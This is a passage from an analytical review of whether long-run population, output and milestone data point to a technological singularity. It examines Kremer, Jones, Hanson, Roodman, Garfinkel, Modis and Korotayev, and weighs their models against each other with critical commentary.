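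He also argues that the Industrial Revolution doesn't account for the whole result. In his figures, population growth was below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, so it was rising long before the Industrial Revolution. He argues that random errors in the early estimates would tend to hide the relation between population size and growth, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, though their ancient figures are also guesses.

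Technology could produce the same hyperbola even if population had no effect on it. If λ were 0 and φ about 4, technology's growth rate would rise with its level, and population would merely follow. Kremer rules this out with modern data. Technology doubled after the war, which should have made it grow eight times as fast, but nothing like that happened. He allows that φ might have been 4 until recently and then dropped below 1, but he sees no good reason for such a drop.

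### Regions cut off by the sea

His other test uses a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The separated populations started with similar technology but could no longer learn from each other. Larger regions had room for more people, so by Kremer's argument they should have advanced faster. He compared the regions around 1500, just after Columbus had restored contact between the two largest.

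| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | The inhabitants had died out |

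The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if the two were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Tasmania does not clearly fit the ranking by population density, but he points out that more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania gets enough rain.

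He also tried to predict the densities. He gave all regions the same starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the value of c/(1 − α) that brings Europe, Asia and Africa to 4.85 by 1500. The model then gives 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, so it correctly predicts almost no growth in either. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table.

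Kremer suggests several reasons for the gap, including a larger population in 10,000 BC and weak contact across the Sahara. Correcting for both raises his prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. But in his original calculation, the parameter value that fits Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500 makes their population infinite in the 1570s. That value is also more than six times as high as the one from his world population data. The ranking of the regions supports his argument, but the simplest hyperbola is too crude to describe them separately.

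### Few cases, geography and institutions

Four or five regions are a small sample, and the odds of 1 in 24 hold only if nothing else varies with land area. But a large landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals that people might domesticate, so geography could have given Europe, Asia and Africa their lead even if the number of inventors made no difference.

Tasmania is harder to explain in this way. Its people once made bone tools but lost the skill, although they still had the materials. The geographer Jared Diamond, whose work Kremer draws on, attributed the island's simple technology to its small population. In a small group, a craft can vanish if a few skilled people die before teaching it. However, Tasmania is only one case, and Kremer's main model does not allow for technology being lost.

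Reverse causation is another difficulty. Kremer himself says that technology raises population, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that population raises technology. This weakens his test on world population much more than his test on separated regions, which ranks the regions by land area. The sea had fixed those areas before the inhabitants invented farming.

Another objection is that institutions matter as well as population. In 1750, just before the Industrial Revolution, Europe had 140 million people, fewer than India (175 million) or China (225 million), yet the revolution began in Europe. Kremer replies that these regions had long exchanged technology, so his model does not predict which of them would lead. He accepts that income, politics and economic institutions affect how inventive people are, and that they may matter more than population in comparisons between countries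 or over short periods. He expects such differences to average out over many centuries.

Jones gives institutions a larger role. His model has the same loop between people and ideas, but in his simulation the most important factor in the change to modern growth was that inventors came to receive a larger share of output. This limits how far Kremer's argument applies to the Singularity hypothesis, because if institutions can outweigh population for a century or two, a pattern covering ten thousand years is a poor guide to the next few decades.

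### A shrinking population

Most growth models assume that the population is constant or growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if it shrinks forever, as it would if women everywhere went on having fewer than two children on average. In the outcome he called the "Empty Planet", knowledge and income per head approach a ceiling while the population falls towards zero.

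The ceiling exists even if φ is 1, the value at which a constant population produces endless exponential growth. Each generation of inventors is smaller than the last, and their contributions add up to a finite total. If income per head grows by 1% a year at first and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income levels off at 2.7 times its starting level.

If ideas become harder to find, the ceiling is much lower. Jones used φ = −2 with λ = 1, and φ = −1 with λ = 0.75, which he based on case studies of modern research. Income then levels off only 60% to 90% above its starting point, with half of that gain coming in the first 50 to 75 years. Jones prints 85 to 133 years, but his formula gives those figures for a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. These values of φ are hard to reconcile with Kremer's history. With φ at −2 and θ at 3, the old loop would have produced only exponential growth,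 so either ideas were easier to find in the past or the model leaves something out.

According to Jones, a small but constant population keeps adding ideas, and its income rises without limit, although more and more slowly. But even a large population eventually runs out of inventors if it keeps shrinking.

He also found that a country or a world can act too late to reverse a population decline. Parents in his model ignore the ideas their children will contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants. Early on, a government could correct this by subsidising families, and both population and income would grow indefinitely. But as the population shrinks, knowledge per person increases and one more person's ideas add less to it. In his main example, with the population shrinking by 0.5% a year, the point of no return comes when technology is growing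 by less than 0.1% a year. After that, even a planner who counts the value of children's ideas would let the population decline.

Jones says that none of this is a forecast. Groups with many children might come to make up most of the population, people might live much longer, or machines might do enough of the research to replace the missing inventors. He thinks better schooling is a less promising substitute, because each generation would have to gain more from it than the last. But he also assumes that people never lose knowledge. If some decayed every year, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

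*Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, is more pessimistic about how firms would behave. Many inventions are profitable only because a large market spreads their fixed costs over many customers. In a shrinking economy, he argues, firms would give up some of these inventions and patch old systems instead of replacing them. He concludes that any technical solution would have to arrive before the decline begins.

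### Recent evidence on falling birth rates

Births per 100 people fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to Stone Center's *Birth Rates and Economic Growth* (2026). If fewer people meant slower progress within each country, the countries where births fell most should have done worse.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) found that output per working-age adult grew faster in countries with lower birth rates. In the United States, wages grew faster in local areas with lower birth rates. The paper also found no reduction in total output. More schooling, more women in paid work and the decline of farming did not explain the pattern. The paper attributes it to firms developing and adopting labour-saving technology when young workers are scarce.

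This is good evidence against the common fear that low birth rates soon make a country poorer, but weaker evidence against Kremer and Jones, whose arguments concern the total number of people contributing ideas. A country with few births can import inventions from the rest of the world, and the world's population more than tripled during the seven decades that Acemoglu and colleagues studied. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* (2026) adds that because ideas cross borders easily, no country can escape the effects of a smaller world population.

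But their explanation adds a factor missing from Kremer's model, in which each person's inventiveness does not depend on how scarce workers are. If scarcity makes firms invent more, c rises as the workforce shrinks, and progress slows less than Jones calculated. For the ceiling to disappear, c would have to keep rising roughly as fast as L^λ falls. The evidence covers seven decades in which the world's population grew, so it cannot show whether that would happen.

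In *The Child Quantity-Quality Trade-Off and Endogenous R&D in Economic Growth*, Yi and Zhou (2025) model parents as choosing between having more children and educating fewer of them better, a choice Jones left out of his main model. The economy in their model still passes from a Malthusian phase through prosperity and ageing to stagnation.

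## World output: one accelerating curve or a few separate steps

World population growth peaked around 1970, but the world economy kept growing quickly because people were getting richer. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices, doubled between 2000 and 2019. At the average pace of the first millennium AD, doubling would have taken about 1,600 years.

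Researchers describe this long acceleration in two ways. Some say growth has always sped up as the economy got bigger, and that the agricultural and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single curve. Others say the economy grew at a roughly steady rate for thousands of years at a time, then jumped to a much faster one. The difference affects what a few decades of steady growth imply for the Singularity hypothesis. They are a lull if growth normally accelerates, but they are normal if history moves in steps, in which case researchers can't predict the date of the next jump from the curve.

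### How economists estimate ancient output

Economists estimate world output for dates as early as 5000 BC by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. For income per person, they rely mainly on the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated world income for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and several later dates.

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended Maddison's figures back in time in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He set income in 10,000 BC at $400 a year in 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. For dates before 1500 that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell in step with population. His series therefore shows world income per head falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, because population fell, even though historians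 think that European incomes rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land.

From 10,000 BC to 1700, output in this series rises about 250-fold, while population rises 150-fold and income per head only 1.6-fold. The early output record is therefore the population record multiplied by a nearly constant income per head, so it can't independently confirm the acceleration that von Foerster and Kremer found in population. Income per head adds much to output growth only after 1700. Between then and 2019, population grew 13-fold and income per head 15-fold.

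In 1998, the economist J. Bradford De Long built an earlier series reaching back to one million BC. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per head was about $1,165 higher for every extra percentage point of population growth. He applied this relation to Kremer's population growth rates to estimate ancient incomes. Roodman objects that the relation comes from the period when people were escaping the Malthusian trap, but De Long applied it to the period when they were stuck in it. De Long's estimates also differ from those Maddison published later. Between the years 1 and 1000, De Long has income per head rising from $404 to $494, whereas Maddison has it falling from $467 to $453.

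De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, because ordinary price statistics miss much of the benefit of new and better goods. Roodman left out this adjustment. He points out that goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and that nobody knows by how much. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes the recent acceleration look sharper.

The population figures are not independent either, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's estimates for decades. Published figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this does not show that they are accurate.

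With those warnings, Roodman's series gives the following average growth rates:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 0.005% |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 0.06% |
| 1000 to 200 BC | 0.14% |
| 200 BC to AD 1000 | 0.05% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% |
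| 1950 to 2019 | 3.9% |

The growth rate rose enormously over the whole period, but not steadily. From 200 BC to about AD 1000, growth was slower than in the eight centuries before.

### Hanson's sequence of modes

Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version of the step account in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000). He treated the economy as a mixture of a few activities, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing activity can start out so small that it makes no visible difference for centuries. Once it outgrows the older activity, the whole economy grows at the faster rate.

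He took De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures, and fitted curves to the resulting 54 data points by minimizing the squared errors in the logarithm of output. In the May 2000 revision he tried two ways of combining the modes. The simpler way adds exponentials, and it needed four for a good fit. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to match.

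In the second version, if the old mode would produce x and the new one y, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In Hanson's model, the parameter a controls how the output of two growth modes combines. When a = 1, the two outputs are added. A large a makes total output follow whichever mode is bigger, so the switch is sudden, while a value close to zero blends the two growth rates over a long period. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He reads the high value as a sign that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and the low value as a sign that farming and industry helped each other.

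| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest from (sum) | Doubling time (blend) | Largest from (blend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The typical error was 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the blend, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors Hanson's versions, because each has eight constants that can be adjusted to fit the data, while a hyperbola has two or three.

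The foraging mode is also based on very little data. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population figures: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The second figure lies close to an exponential curve drawn from the first to the start of farming, which makes steady growth look plausible. Roodman traced the half million to what seems to be an arithmetic error. The original paper multiplied an inhabited area by a population density, and the correct product is 9.65 million, more than twice the population in Roodman's series for 10,000 BC. When Roodman wrote to the paper's author, the author readily assumed there was a mistake.

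### How Hanson inferred a faster mode

Hanson then estimated how fast a further mode would grow if it resembled the earlier ones. In the blended version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging did, and industry doubles it about 150 times as fast as farming did. He got a third ratio, also about 150, by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

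He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, and the same reasoning applied to it gives a doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. His estimate has a narrow range because it merges the two most recent terms into a single jump. In the last version of the paper, Hanson (2000) says only that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

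The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. Foraging and farming each multiplied world output by a few hundred before a faster mode replaced it. If a faster mode had replaced industry after similar growth, it would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Hanson got 2067, 2075 and 2120 by counting the doublings of each mode separately instead of the doublings of total output.

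He also tested the method by fitting the curves only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The blend, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. These are respectable forecasts, but they only test whether the method can predict the continuation of a mode already under way. The claim about a future mode rests on two economic transitions and some fossil evidence.

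### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman took the other side and asked whether a single equation could produce the whole record, including its ups and downs. In simplified form, with Y for gross world product, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

The constant s sets the overall speed, and δ accounts for things wearing out. The exponent B determines the kind of growth. A value of 0 gives an exponential, and 1 gives a plain hyperbola. Without shocks, any value above 0 leads to a finite-time singularity.

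Kremer fitted his equation with one simple error for each interval, whether the interval lasted ten years or thousands. Roodman introduced small shocks that arrive all the time and change the size of the economy, so that a plague delays all later growth and a lucky early invention brings it forward. He borrowed the mathematics that economists use to price share options. In simulated histories with a known B of 0.55, Roodman's estimates were typically off by 0.05, and estimates by Kremer's method by 0.14.

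His preferred estimate from the real data is B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate rises by about 47% each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. This is a much gentler acceleration than Kremer's, but it still ends in a singularity.

Roodman ran the equation forward many times from the output of 2019, with different random shocks, and recorded when each path reached infinity. Half of them did so by 2047, and the 95% range for that median is 16 years either way. The chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. These figures depend on which data he included:

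| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From one million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From one million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

He prefers the last row because language, which allowed ideas to spread quickly, is only about 40,000 to 50,000 years old, and because the booms and recessions in yearly data are a poor guide to the long run. Using yearly data moves the date by two or three decades, more than the stated margin of error. The tiny chance of no explosion holds only if the equation is exactly right, so it isn't a forecast.

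Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the singularity as a warning that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. In one simulation, he added natural resources that grow back slowly and that production uses up. As the explosion approached, resources collapsed and output fell to zero.

The equation also fails a test that Roodman devised. For each date in the record, he fitted the equation only to earlier data, simulated thousands of continuations, and checked where actual output fell among them. If the equation were right, the results would be spread evenly from the lowest percentile to the highest. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), his account for general readers, reports that output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile.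 Three such results in a row are hard to attribute to chance, and Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

### The case that the early data cannot show a smooth curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output until the twentieth century. He argued that figures from before the last few centuries are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been a single break.

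A small calculation with Roodman's series supports him. World output grew by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.083% a year from then to 1500, so the growth rate doubled well before industrialization. But this result assumes a population of 168 million in the year 1. The United Nations series that Johansen and Sornette used has about 300 million. With that figure and everything else unchanged, output grew by 0.045% a year in both periods, so the acceleration before 1500 disappears. Roodman gives his population estimate for the year 1 a margin of error of 75% either way, which reaches almost to 300 million.

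He checked whether errors in the early data affect his results, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But he raised or lowered all the early figures together, so the errors partly cancelled out in the growth rates. His check doesn't cover a single ancient figure being too low while the others are about right. He also found that plain exponential growth fits the whole record far worse than his equation does. But nobody in this dispute defends a single exponential from 10,000 BC to today, and Hanson's modes would also fit the record better than one.

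In the discussion that followed his paper, Garfinkel reported a direct test in which he fitted an equation much like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. The range stops just short of Roodman's 0.55. It includes zero, so the figures are compatible with plain exponential growth. Garfinkel added that the data are too unreliable for the result to mean much either way.

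Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each century as a rough guide to a region's population. In several regions, the counts show a burst of growth around the start of intensive farming rather than a slow, continuous acceleration. But the bursts came at different times in different places, so growth for the world as a whole could still look fairly smooth. It is also unclear whether archaeologists can date "intensive farming" separately from the population growth it is meant to explain. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that these counts are useless for the question.

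His other argument is that farming and industrial economies grow for different reasons. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and gradually acquired more draught animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, organised research, banks and mass schooling. Garfinkel argues that these industrial changes set each other off, which would explain why growth rose suddenly, whereas unrelated changes would be spread out over time. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for instance, a trade boom raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth building, and the machines made it worthwhile to invent more.

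He considered the step account and the single accelerating curve about equally plausible. He favoured a third account, in which growth before industrialisation followed no neat pattern but stayed below some ceiling.

### Roodman's reply

Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of the paper. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), when a singularity requires only that B be above 0. A B of 0.55 contradicts Kremer's strict hyperbola, but the curve still reaches infinity in finite time.

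Roodman also asked for a clearer standard of fit. Any curve can be said to fit any data if the gaps between them are counted as errors. To compare two accounts, one has to specify how the errors should behave, for example that an error in one century doesn't make an error in the same direction more likely in the next, and then check whether they do. Roodman's own equation failed this kind of test, and Hanson never ran one. Roodman knew of no simple equation that produces growth in steps, so the step account describes the record without explaining what causes a jump.

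His last point is that the steps could themselves add up to a singularity. If each mode is over a hundred times faster than the one before and lasts for about as many doublings, the modes get shorter just as quickly. If output doubled every two weeks in one mode, it would double every two or three hours in the next, and the whole series would end in a finite time. This follows only if the jumps continue, and two transitions are weak evidence that they will. Still, the possibility means that past steps are not, by themselves, an argument against future acceleration.

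### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The accounts differ most clearly about the centuries before 1800. A smooth curve requires growth to have sped up noticeably between the years 1 and 1700, whereas if farming was a single growth mode, growth should have fluctuated around a constant rate.

Long-run incomes in a single country are better evidence here than world totals, because historians can work them out from wages and prices without guessing the population. Roodman's series for France uses sources such as records of work on Chartres Cathedral. In 2011 prices, French income per head was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, with somewhat lower values in between. By 1870 it was $3,086. Income that shows no lasting rise for four centuries and then grows 1% a year looks much more like a step than a curve. Roodman's equation did worse on the French figures than on world output, and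 a typical simulated history exploded before 6000 BC.

Industry began in England, however, rather than France. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate English productivity from wages and population. They find no growth before about 1600, then slow growth that sped up in the nineteenth century. The flat stretch before 1600 counts against a smooth curve, but the later growth isn't a clean jump either, because it started two centuries before the steam-powered factory and then accelerated.

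The timing is also hard to interpret. After 1500, maize and potatoes from the Americas fed many more people in Europe, Asia and Africa. This belongs to the underlying trend if it was a result of better ships, but hides the trend if it was a lucky accident.

In a Malthusian economy, flat incomes don't rule out progress, so tests on income also need population figures for the same place. Separate histories of the isolated regions that Kremer compared would be ideal, but Roodman considered using them and dropped the idea. His source has only seven population figures for the Americas between 10,000 BC and 1500, and Eurasia dominates the world total anyway.

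In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposed a test for the time before farming. If foraging was one long growth mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, though many archaeologists once believed there was one. Growth should have sped up gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming was fully under way about 5,000 years ago. He cites finds that fit this, including stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but a transition that takes 95,000 years is hard to tell from a smooth curve, so they fit Roodman's account about as well as Hanson's.

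### World growth since 1950

The two accounts make different predictions about the recent past, which has by far the best data. The table uses Roodman's series, which runs to 2019. The last column shows the growth rate his preferred equation predicts from the level of output at the start of each period.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per head | Roodman's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
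| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 2010–19 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

World output grew fastest in the 1960s. It has grown by 3% to 4% a year in every decade since, while the economy became more than five times as large. Under Roodman's equation, growth should have more than doubled over that time and passed 7% a year in 2019. The economy ran ahead of the equation until the 1970s and has fallen further behind it in every decade since 1980. In Roodman's own test, too, the last four values in his record are all unusually low compared with the equation's predictions from earlier data.

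Newer data has also pushed back the predicted date of the explosion. The median date was 2031 when Roodman used data up to 2000, and 2047 when he added the next 19 years. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the equation gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, more than eight times the rate of the 2010s.

Some of the recent growth cannot last, because it comes from poor countries adopting methods that rich ones already use. In France, which Roodman chose to represent the technological frontier, income per head grew by 4% a year between 1950 and 1970, 2% between 1970 and 2000, and 0.7% between 2000 and 2019. The 4% included some catching up after the war. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that growth per head at the frontier has been constant over the longer span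 of 150 years.

Roodman regards this steadiness as the real puzzle. In standard growth models, if output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, growth either speeds up or collapses. Growth is steady only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. Jones proposes population as that input, but American income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman therefore cannot rule out that these two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from the old curve.

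*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers a simpler explanation: the demographic transition broke the feedback loop between population and ideas, so there is no reason to expect the growth rate to have risen since the late nineteenth century. If so, growth may have accelerated smoothly until then and since stopped accelerating. Roodman's equation can't represent this because output is its only variable.

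Hanson's preferred version has not matched actual growth well either. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, the industrial mode would eventually bring growth of nearly 12% a year, and the blend implies about 5.5% in 2020, against an actual rate of 3.6%. De Long's quality adjustment accounts for about 0.7 points of the gap, but the implied rate is still nearly 5% without it. Hanson's plain sum of exponentials is closer, with a steady industrial doubling time of 15 years, or roughly 4% growth a year without the adjustment.

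So the past seventy years best match the least dramatic version of history, in which the world economy moved to a faster growth rate and stayed there. But seventy years is a short time in either account. World output has doubled fewer than four times since 1950, while Hanson estimates that it doubled more than seven times under farming before industry took over.

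## Lists of historical turning points

Estimates of population and output are sparse for the time before farming, and there are none for the time before humans. Some writers therefore measure the pace of change with a milestone list, a dated list of major turning points such as the first cells, the control of fire, writing, the steam engine and the Internet. They calculate the pace at each turning point as one divided by the gap before the next, so a gap of 50 years means two turning points per century. By this measure, change is accelerating if the gaps keep shrinking.

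A list of historical turning points can cover billions of years and doesn't require prices or head counts, but it depends on which events someone chooses. Kurzweil used the best-known list, compiled by Theodore Modis, as evidence that the Singularity is near, while Modis thinks it shows that change is at its peak.

### How Modis compiled his list

Modis, a physicist and forecaster, published the list in 2002 and later explained its weaknesses in a book chapter, Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and one from Paul Boyer, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. He sorted the events into time intervals that get longer the further back they lie, looked for clusters, and turned each cluster into a "canonical" milestone with an average date. This gave him 28 milestones. The first is the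 Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to 1995, is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

He considered only twelve of the fifteen timelines independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One came from homework that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most specialists covered only their own period, so some parts of the list rest on many opinions and others on few.

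The names of the milestones are less fixed than the dates. In a 2003 version of the list, people learned techniques for starting fire 19,200 years ago and invented agriculture 11,000 years ago. The 2012 version swaps the two events. This does not affect the pace of change, because the calculation uses only the dates.

### Kurzweil's countdown chart

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains several versions of a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, as if the time between major events were approaching zero. Kurzweil expected the Singularity in 2045.

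Modis says in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022) that all these charts show the data behind his 28 milestones. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev found that Kurzweil credits Modis for only one of the charts. Korotayev could not trace the source of another.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

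Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term history with mathematical models, wanted to know which curve the milestones follow. He took the credited list, which has 27 milestones because it starts with the Milky Way instead of the Big Bang, and converted every gap into a pace. He then searched for the formula and the singularity date that fit best. With t as the calendar year, the result was

pace = 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones per year

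This curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation (R² = 0.999). An exponential curve fits far worse, with an R² of 0.28 in a new edition of the study, Korotayev (2025), *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the acceleration exponential rather than hyperbolic.

The disagreement is partly about whether to plot the pace of change against milestone number or calendar time. If each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, the pace doubles with every milestone. It therefore grows exponentially with milestone number but hyperbolically with calendar time, becoming infinite at a definite date.

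Korotayev repeated the analysis with a list that the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without seeing Modis's. It covers what Panov called biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, plus the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The best fit was 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991, which puts the singularity in 2027. This date and the one from Modis's list are both very close to 2026.87, the singularity in the 1960 population equation.

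Korotayev nevertheless thinks the singularity marks an inflection point after which progress slows for a long time, rather than an explosion. He thinks the pace of change has already fallen below the hyperbolic curve it had followed, as world population did.

He may be right about the slowdown, but he bases it on population and economic data because neither milestone list shows one. The hyperbola fits both lists right up to their last gap. If it had continued after 1995, with the time left before 2029 roughly halving at each step, further milestones would have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. By October 2026 the formula predicts almost one a year. Whether milestones have come as often as it predicts depends on what one counts as a milestone.

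The date is also less certain than the close fit suggests. Moving the singularity from 2000 to 2029 changes the time remaining at the invention of writing by only 0.6%, and the difference is smaller for older events. The last few gaps therefore almost entirely determine the date, although the chart covers ten billion years. Panov had used another method on his own list and got 2004. Sergey Grinchenko's similar calculation in 2001 gave 1981.

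### What the method does to any evenly thinned list

Take an imaginary list in which every event is half as old as the one before it, for example events 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gap after each event is half its age, so the pace is

1/(age/2) = 2/age

If each event on a list is a fixed fraction as old as the one before, the list produces a perfect hyperbola with its singularity at the date the list was written, whatever the events are. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to each event being 51% as old as the one before.

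The 2003 version of Modis's list comes close to this pattern.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 61% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
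| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

In the full list, the smallest share is 34% and the largest is the 90% in the last row.

These shares explain the high R². Each event on a list falls between the previous one and the present, so the gap between two events can't be longer than the age of the earlier one. Ages in the list run from ten billion years down to fifty years, so whether a gap is a third of the age or nine tenths of it has little effect on R². Even 27 dates chosen at random over the same span, with an equal chance of falling in each tenfold stretch of age, would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

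Modis's dates are more regular than random ones, partly because of his procedure. He looked for clusters of events within time intervals that are wider for older events, so two ancient events a million years apart count as one milestone, while two recent events fifty years apart count as two.

The formula also overstates the number of milestones by about half, even though its fit has an R² of 0.999. Adding up the pace from the origin of the Milky Way to 1995 gives about 40 milestones, but the list has 27. This is because the method assigns the average pace over each gap to the date the gap begins, when the pace was still lower. The error does not change the shape of the curve.

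### Acceleration or memory

A world that really accelerates could produce the imaginary list, but so could people who remember recent events in more detail than old ones.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility about a list of his own. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he measured history in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from 2040. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date. Hunters had bows and arrows at 256 lifetimes, farming began at 128, and writing appeared at 64. The intervals keep halving, down to the first commercial computers and spacecraft at one lifetime and personal computers and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. Because each event in such a list comes halfway between the previous one and 2040, the pace in year t is 2/(2040 − t) events per year by construction.

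Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust it. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the year 2040, so he might have picked events that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at recent events. Printing had reached Europe around 1444, Columbus sailed to America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. Assuming the intervals would keep halving, the historian would have expected history to converge around 1540.

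He suggested that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to intervals that double in length going back in time. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. People in any century would see important events crowding towards the present, which might be why there have always been prophets who thought the end was near.

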